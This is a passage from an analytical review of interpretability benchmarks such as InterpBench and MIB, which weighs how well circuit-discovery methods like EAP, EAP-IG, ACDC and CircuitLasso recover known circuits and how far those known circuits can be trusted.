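Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, including Gupta and Arcuschin, built *MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark for interpretability methods. It has two tracks, one for circuit discovery and one for methods that locate particular variables inside a network. The circuit track scores circuits in pretrained language models by faithfulness, but it also includes one model with a known circuit, trained with the InterpBench method to do a simplified version of the IOI task. This model has as many layers and heads as InterpBench's own IOI model and took 70 hours to train on one GPU.

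Gupta and colleagues tested two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations from one input's values to the other's, one layer at a time. EAP-IG-inputs blends only the input embeddings and lets the network compute everything after them, which takes fewer runs. They cite the work behind the activations version as the source of their EAP-IG. The table also includes Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), which learns a mask over edges, as Edge SP does.

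The last column is for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It shows the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Faithfulness gap on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with interchange interventions | 0.73 | 0.03 |
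| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact edge patching swaps every edge in turn and measures the true effect. It had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

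Neither reason is fully convincing. Too few examples would add noise, which should pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.28 means that circuit edges tended to rank below the others. EAP, which approximates exact patching, also treats edges separately, yet it scored 0.73. The problem isn't limited to the known circuit. On the IOI task in Qwen-2.5, another pretrained model, exact patching had a faithfulness gap of 0.49, against 0.15 for EAP with the same kind of ablation.

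ACDC was not among the methods tested. Like exact patching, it intervenes on edges, but it measures each edge's effect with the edges it removed earlier still removed, so the poor result for exact patching may not apply to ACDC.

On GPT-2 small, EAP found much more faithful circuits with interchange interventions than with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because their faithfulness test also uses interchange interventions. On the known circuit, mean ablation scored 0.05 higher. That is weak evidence from a single model, especially since random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. Still, the results don't suggest that the large advantage in faithfulness comes from finding more of the true circuit.

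Most newer methods have not been checked against known circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. Several matched or beat the earlier methods on faithfulness, but the results include no known-circuit scores.

### Missed and spurious edges

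AUROC measures how well a method ranks edges, but a researcher who wants a circuit must choose one set of edges. Yin, Wei and colleagues counted the mistakes in such sets on the same 16 models and the IOI model in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). They introduced CircuitLasso, which makes no interventions. It records activations on many inputs and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The nonzero coefficients indicate the edges.

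They compared the linear version of CircuitLasso with EAP and the inputs version of EAP-IG. The averages per model, over the 16 program-based models, were:

| Method | Missed edges | Spurious edges | Share of circuit edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 30% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 40% |

Missed edges made up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso. This balance depends partly on the cutoff, since a looser one would include more circuit edges but also more spurious ones. CircuitLasso's main advantage was speed. It averaged 16 seconds per model, compared with 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG.

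These error counts look low only because the circuits are small. Yin and colleagues count between 2 and 8 edges per circuit, and nine of the 16 circuits have just 2. The average is 3.3 edges, so a method that returned none would average 3.3 errors per model. EAP averaged 3.1, hardly better, while EAP-IG averaged 2.2 and CircuitLasso about 2.4. On the task of reporting whether numbers rise or fall, all three methods missed all 3 circuit edges and added 2 wrong ones. On the task of extracting the unique tokens from a sequence, each made at least 11 errors on a circuit with 8 edges.

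EAP made fewer errors than EAP-IG on the IOI model, reversing their order on the 16 program-based models. Yin and colleagues report averages over all 17 models of 3.61 errors for EAP, 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.16 for CircuitLasso. Subtracting the errors on the program-based models from the totals leaves about 12 errors on the IOI model for EAP and about 16 each for EAP-IG and CircuitLasso. EAP also scored slightly higher than EAP-IG-inputs on the IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but EAP-IG's clear lead over EAP on the small program-based models may not extend to larger circuits.

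## How far the known circuits can be trusted as a test

A discovery method's score on InterpBench is informative only if the known circuits are correct and the models are similar enough to the networks researchers want to understand. Gupta and colleagues tested both conditions and concluded that the models "correctly implement the desired circuits", but some of their results make this less certain.

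### Ablating the nodes outside the circuit

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) already uses interchange interventions, so Gupta and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation on the 16 main program-based models.

When InterpBench ablated one node at a time by replacing its activation with the mean, nodes outside the circuit had effects of at most 0.09, no larger than under interchange interventions. Under zero ablation, no outside node had any effect in eight models. But in Case 4, which subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses so far from the fraction of opening ones, the median outside node had an effect of 0.75. In the spam model, zeroing a node in the circuit never changed the output, while zeroing one node outside it changed the output 10% of the time.

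Constant outputs could explain part of this. The strictness loss allows nodes outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which mean ablation preserves and zero ablation removes. A large effect under zero ablation therefore doesn't show that training failed. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

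InterpBench also measures the size of the outputs of nodes outside the known circuits. Most of those with large zero-ablation effects had small outputs that varied little, which fits the explanation that they act as constants. The example given is less convincing. An attention head in the "x"-counting model has an effect of 0.42, but its output has an average size of 1.51 and a standard deviation of 0.55, whereas a constant would have a standard deviation of zero. InterpBench leaves another node unexplained, the last MLP of a model that counts words by length.

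The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. A true circuit should pass this test, but several of these circuits don't. The table gives results for eight models. Accuracy is the share of outputs that stay the same, or stay within 0.05 for the two tasks with numerical outputs (Cases 3 and 4).

| Model | Largest effect of one outside node (mean) | Largest effect of one outside node (zero) | Accuracy, all outside nodes at means | Accuracy, all outside nodes at zero |
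|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting "x" (Case 3) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Parentheses (Case 4) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Returning the input (Case 8) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Repeating tokens (Case 26) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Removing duplicates (Case 19) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Number trend (Case 13) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Spam (Case 20) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
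| Emoji sentiment (Case 36) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With mean ablation, the other eight models scored between 0.74 and 0.97.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. First, ablating many nodes together can put the rest of the network into states that never occur on real inputs, a problem they expect in any realistic model. Second, a tolerance of 0.05 is strict for numerical outputs. With mean ablation, the "x"-counting model's accuracy rises to 28.9% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5.

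The point about tolerance doesn't help much, because the right answers in this task are fractions between 0 and 1. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5, and an error of 0.25 is a quarter of the range. Tolerance also doesn't matter for the model that returns its input, which has categorical outputs and still gets more than a third of them wrong.

The point about unusual states is a better defence of the circuits, but an incomplete one. If the nodes outside the circuit output constants, replacing them with their means would change nothing, at least if the means are taken separately at each position. So in most of these models, some outside nodes must vary with the input, and the rest of the network must be sensitive to them in combination. In the model that returns its input, replacing any single outside node with its mean changes at most 1% of outputs, but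 replacing all of them changes 37%. This pattern could come from unusual states or from backup behaviour, which Evan Anders feared the original recipe would allow.

One way to separate the two explanations is to give all the outside nodes the values they take together on one other input, since those values do occur naturally. Gupta and colleagues don't report this test for the 16 main models. Geng and colleagues ran it on ten of the 69 models added later, whose training swapped random groups of outside nodes. Those ten models still gave their normal answer 97.3% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence for the later models and a reason to prefer them to the 16 main models, which most of the published scores come from.

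All of these checks concern nodes, whereas the AUROC scores are based on edges. Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit, because keeping only the listed edges can cut off part of what those nodes contribute. For one task, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the accuracy of a shared core of edges in five Pythia language models, both with only those edges intact and with all outgoing connections of the same nodes. Keeping all the outgoing connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest.

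Training on node swaps constrains the edges indirectly. If the high-level model sends information from A to C only through B, then C must follow the swapped value of B regardless of A's value, so a direct connection from A to C can have little effect. Still, none of these studies tests whether the listed edges alone are enough to do the task.

### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues measured realism in two ways, both using a transformer trained only on right answers (the "natural" model) as the standard. For the "x"-counting task, they compared histograms of the weights in the first MLP's output matrix using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

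InterpBench also compares how the models' accuracy changes when ACDC prunes them. It runs ACDC at a range of thresholds, each time replacing the rejected nodes with their mean activations and recording the accuracy. It then calculates how closely these accuracies track the natural model's, averaged over five tasks.

| Training | Distance from natural weights | Correlation with natural model under pruning |
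|---|---|---|
| Tracr (compiled) | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Plain IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT models are much closer to the natural model than compiled models are on both measures, and plain IIT models are slightly closer still. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between IIT and SIIT too small to support a substantial claim, but they suggest that the gap under pruning may arise because plain IIT leaves more of the network unconstrained.

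Both measures are narrow. A histogram doesn't show where the weights are, so shuffling a matrix would destroy what it computes without changing the histogram. The pruning comparison used models with the same architecture as the compiled ones, without the spare heads that the released models have. Both measures use a small network trained on the same toy task as the standard, and that network may itself be quite unlike a language model. Gupta and colleagues say that their models are realistic for their size but do very little.

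The models have a sharp boundary between nodes inside and outside the circuit, which the published circuit in GPT-2 small lacks. This boundary is their least realistic property and the one that matters most for circuit discovery. SIIT creates it deliberately, because without it there would be no clear set of correct answers to test discovery methods against.

Some of the tasks are also poor tests of an algorithm. When Anders reviewed the public models in 2024, he found that some "do not work as intended" and that others are pure memorisation. He didn't list the faulty ones, but a model that labels each token as positive, negative or neutral according to its emoji could rely on memorisation, because it needs only a lookup table from tokens to labels, which a single MLP can store.

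He considered five models the most robust:

- counting "x" (Case 3)
- comparing opening and closing parentheses (Case 4)
- classifying tokens as rare, common or frequent (Case 18)
- removing consecutive duplicates (Case 19)
- extracting unique tokens (Case 21)

All five tasks depend on several tokens, so looking up each token separately can't solve them. But the models for these tasks include the two that did worst when Gupta and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit with its mean, and neither of the two that scored 1.00. The models with the most interesting computations therefore tend to have less certain circuits.

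Keeping only these five would also make it hard to compare methods statistically. With five tasks, an exact two-sided signed-rank test gives a p-value of at least 2/32, or about 0.06, even if one method does better on every task.

### Furman's dilemma

The tension between realism and an answer key known to be correct came up on LessWrong, in *Zach Furman's Shortform*. Furman warned that interpretability researchers lack an equivalent of the public benchmarks that quickly expose bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. He cited a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to a 6502 microprocessor, whose workings are fully known. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

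One of InterpBench's authors replied that researchers could require methods to pass this sort of test on networks with known ground truth. They would then only need to build a realistic enough test network, rather than rule out every source of doubt about a method. He said this was the idea behind InterpBench, and he still thought it plausible that a better-executed version could drive progress.

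Furman agreed that the direction was valuable but saw a dilemma. If researchers train a network realistically, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. He didn't consider the problem unsolvable. He concluded that a score on InterpBench can't replace ordinary scientific care, and that researchers shouldn't simply try to raise it as developers do with MMLU, a widely used exam for language models.

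The measurements above fit this dilemma well. Compiled models have circuits that are known with certainty, but their weights are unrealistic. Plain IIT gives the most realistic models of the three, but lets nodes outside the circuit affect the output. SIIT is a compromise, with somewhat uncertain circuits and somewhat artificial models. Furman's worry about the algorithm itself also applies, since GPT-4 wrote many of the programs and a network trained without a prescribed algorithm might solve the same tasks differently.

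Researchers can avoid part of the dilemma by training a network normally and accepting a less detailed answer key. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this to check its own methods. It trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, copying a token from earlier in the prompt and answering from a memorised table. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

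The researchers therefore knew, before running ACDC, that the two rules depended on different components. ACDC's circuits reflected this, with an average overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, without being forced to use a particular algorithm. But the researchers knew only which kind of component each rule needs, so they couldn't check whether any particular edge was right.

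### When a method fails

Anders's puzzle about sparse autoencoders is whether a failure comes from the method or from the training. The same puzzle arises in circuit discovery, but there the other checks can help.

For example, all three methods that Yin and colleagues tested missed every edge of the number-trend circuit. A shared failure could mean that the known circuit is wrong, but here the problem is probably in the methods. The model keeps 96% of its accuracy when everything outside the circuit is replaced with its mean activation, so the circuit's nodes seem to be enough for most of the task, although the listed edges could still be wrong. The "x"-counting model keeps none of its accuracy in the same test, so a method's failure there would be much harder to interpret.

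Gupta and colleagues are more confident about what a method's failure means. They call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits in these models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models either. The argument works if the small models are easier in every way that matters. They are easier in many ways, because they are tiny, do one task each and have clearly separated circuits. But Gupta and colleagues suspect that the training caused the very small gradients in these models. If it did, a method that relies on gradients could fail here and still work on ordinary networks.

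Geng and colleagues found that this can happen, at least when circuits are judged by how often they give the full model's answer on new inputs. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge SP 30 times each on each of 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits. EAP's circuits gave the model's answer 26% of the time on average on the InterpBench model that scales a sequence by its largest element, compared with 90% on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits reached 100% and 98% on the same two tasks.

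This is a limited counterexample to the prediction. EAP did badly on only one other InterpBench task, where it averaged 59%, and it scored above 95% on the remaining eight. The circuit EAP found in GPT-2 small gives the right answers, but that doesn't prove it is the true circuit. Still, the original claim was about faithful results, and by that standard EAP did far better on the larger, natural model.

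Success on InterpBench also doesn't guarantee success on other models. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC on the 16 main models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested both methods on a copying task in Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. The suggested reason is that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form a working circuit. This matters less when a circuit has only two or three edges.

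If a method fails on InterpBench, I would therefore investigate why, and reject the method only if the cause would also be present in ordinary networks.

### Whether faithfulness finds the right circuit

Known circuits could also help answer the more basic question of whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is usually the right one. Two studies from 2026 come close to answering it, but neither compares the circuits it discovers with a known one.

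Geng and colleagues used an existing circuit as the reference for each of 14 tasks. For ten tasks, this was the circuit supplied with an InterpBench model, expanded to include all outgoing connections. For the other four, it was a circuit that people had found in a pretrained language model. The references set the size of the discovered circuits, but the better of two circuits was still the one that gave the full model's answer more often.

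By this measure, the human-found circuits were much less consistent than the InterpBench ones. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as the model only 34% of the time. Faithfulness was also less reliable on the pretrained models, where the worse of two discovered circuits got the better score in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 8.7% on the InterpBench tasks. A researcher who checked a faithfulness score only on InterpBench would probably overestimate its reliability.

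Another part of the study comes closer to testing recovery. Geng and colleagues made damaged copies of each reference circuit by swapping some of its components for others, then checked whether a copy could score better on faithfulness while giving the model's answer less often. With interchange interventions, this happened in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any InterpBench task. With zero ablation, it happened in 77.2% of comparisons on one task and 71.7% on another, where the better-scoring copies gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average.

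This is a weaker argument for interchange interventions than it seems, because the models' training partly favors them. SIIT uses these interventions to determine which nodes count as outside the circuit, and those nodes can still supply constants that zero ablation removes. InterpBench therefore can't provide a neutral comparison of interchange interventions and zero ablation.

Agreement with the full model doesn't identify the known circuit either. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found gave the model's answer more often on average than the known circuit did, by at most 2.5 percentage points, and on the tenth they tied at 100%. The expanded references also contain many connections that may do nothing, so a method that selects the same number of edges could include all the useful ones and use the rest to connect nodes outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues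 don't report how much the discovered circuits overlap with the known ones, and they note that a circuit can match a model's outputs without recovering its mechanism.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had no reference circuit for its main experiment, so it compared 75 ACDC circuits with one another and with the full models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The researchers ran ACDC three times under each of five conditions in five Pythia models. Four conditions each used words from a single frequency range, and the fifth, a control, drew words from all four ranges in proportion to how common they are. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found under a given condition appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits did almost exactly as well on the test data from another run as on the data from their own run.

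In an ordinary network, many sets of edges can do the same job, and it may not be possible to identify one as the true circuit. SIIT is designed to reduce this ambiguity as far as possible by penalising any route to the answer outside the intended circuit. InterpBench can show whether a method finds a circuit when there is meant to be only one, but it reveals little about which circuit the method would return when several would work.
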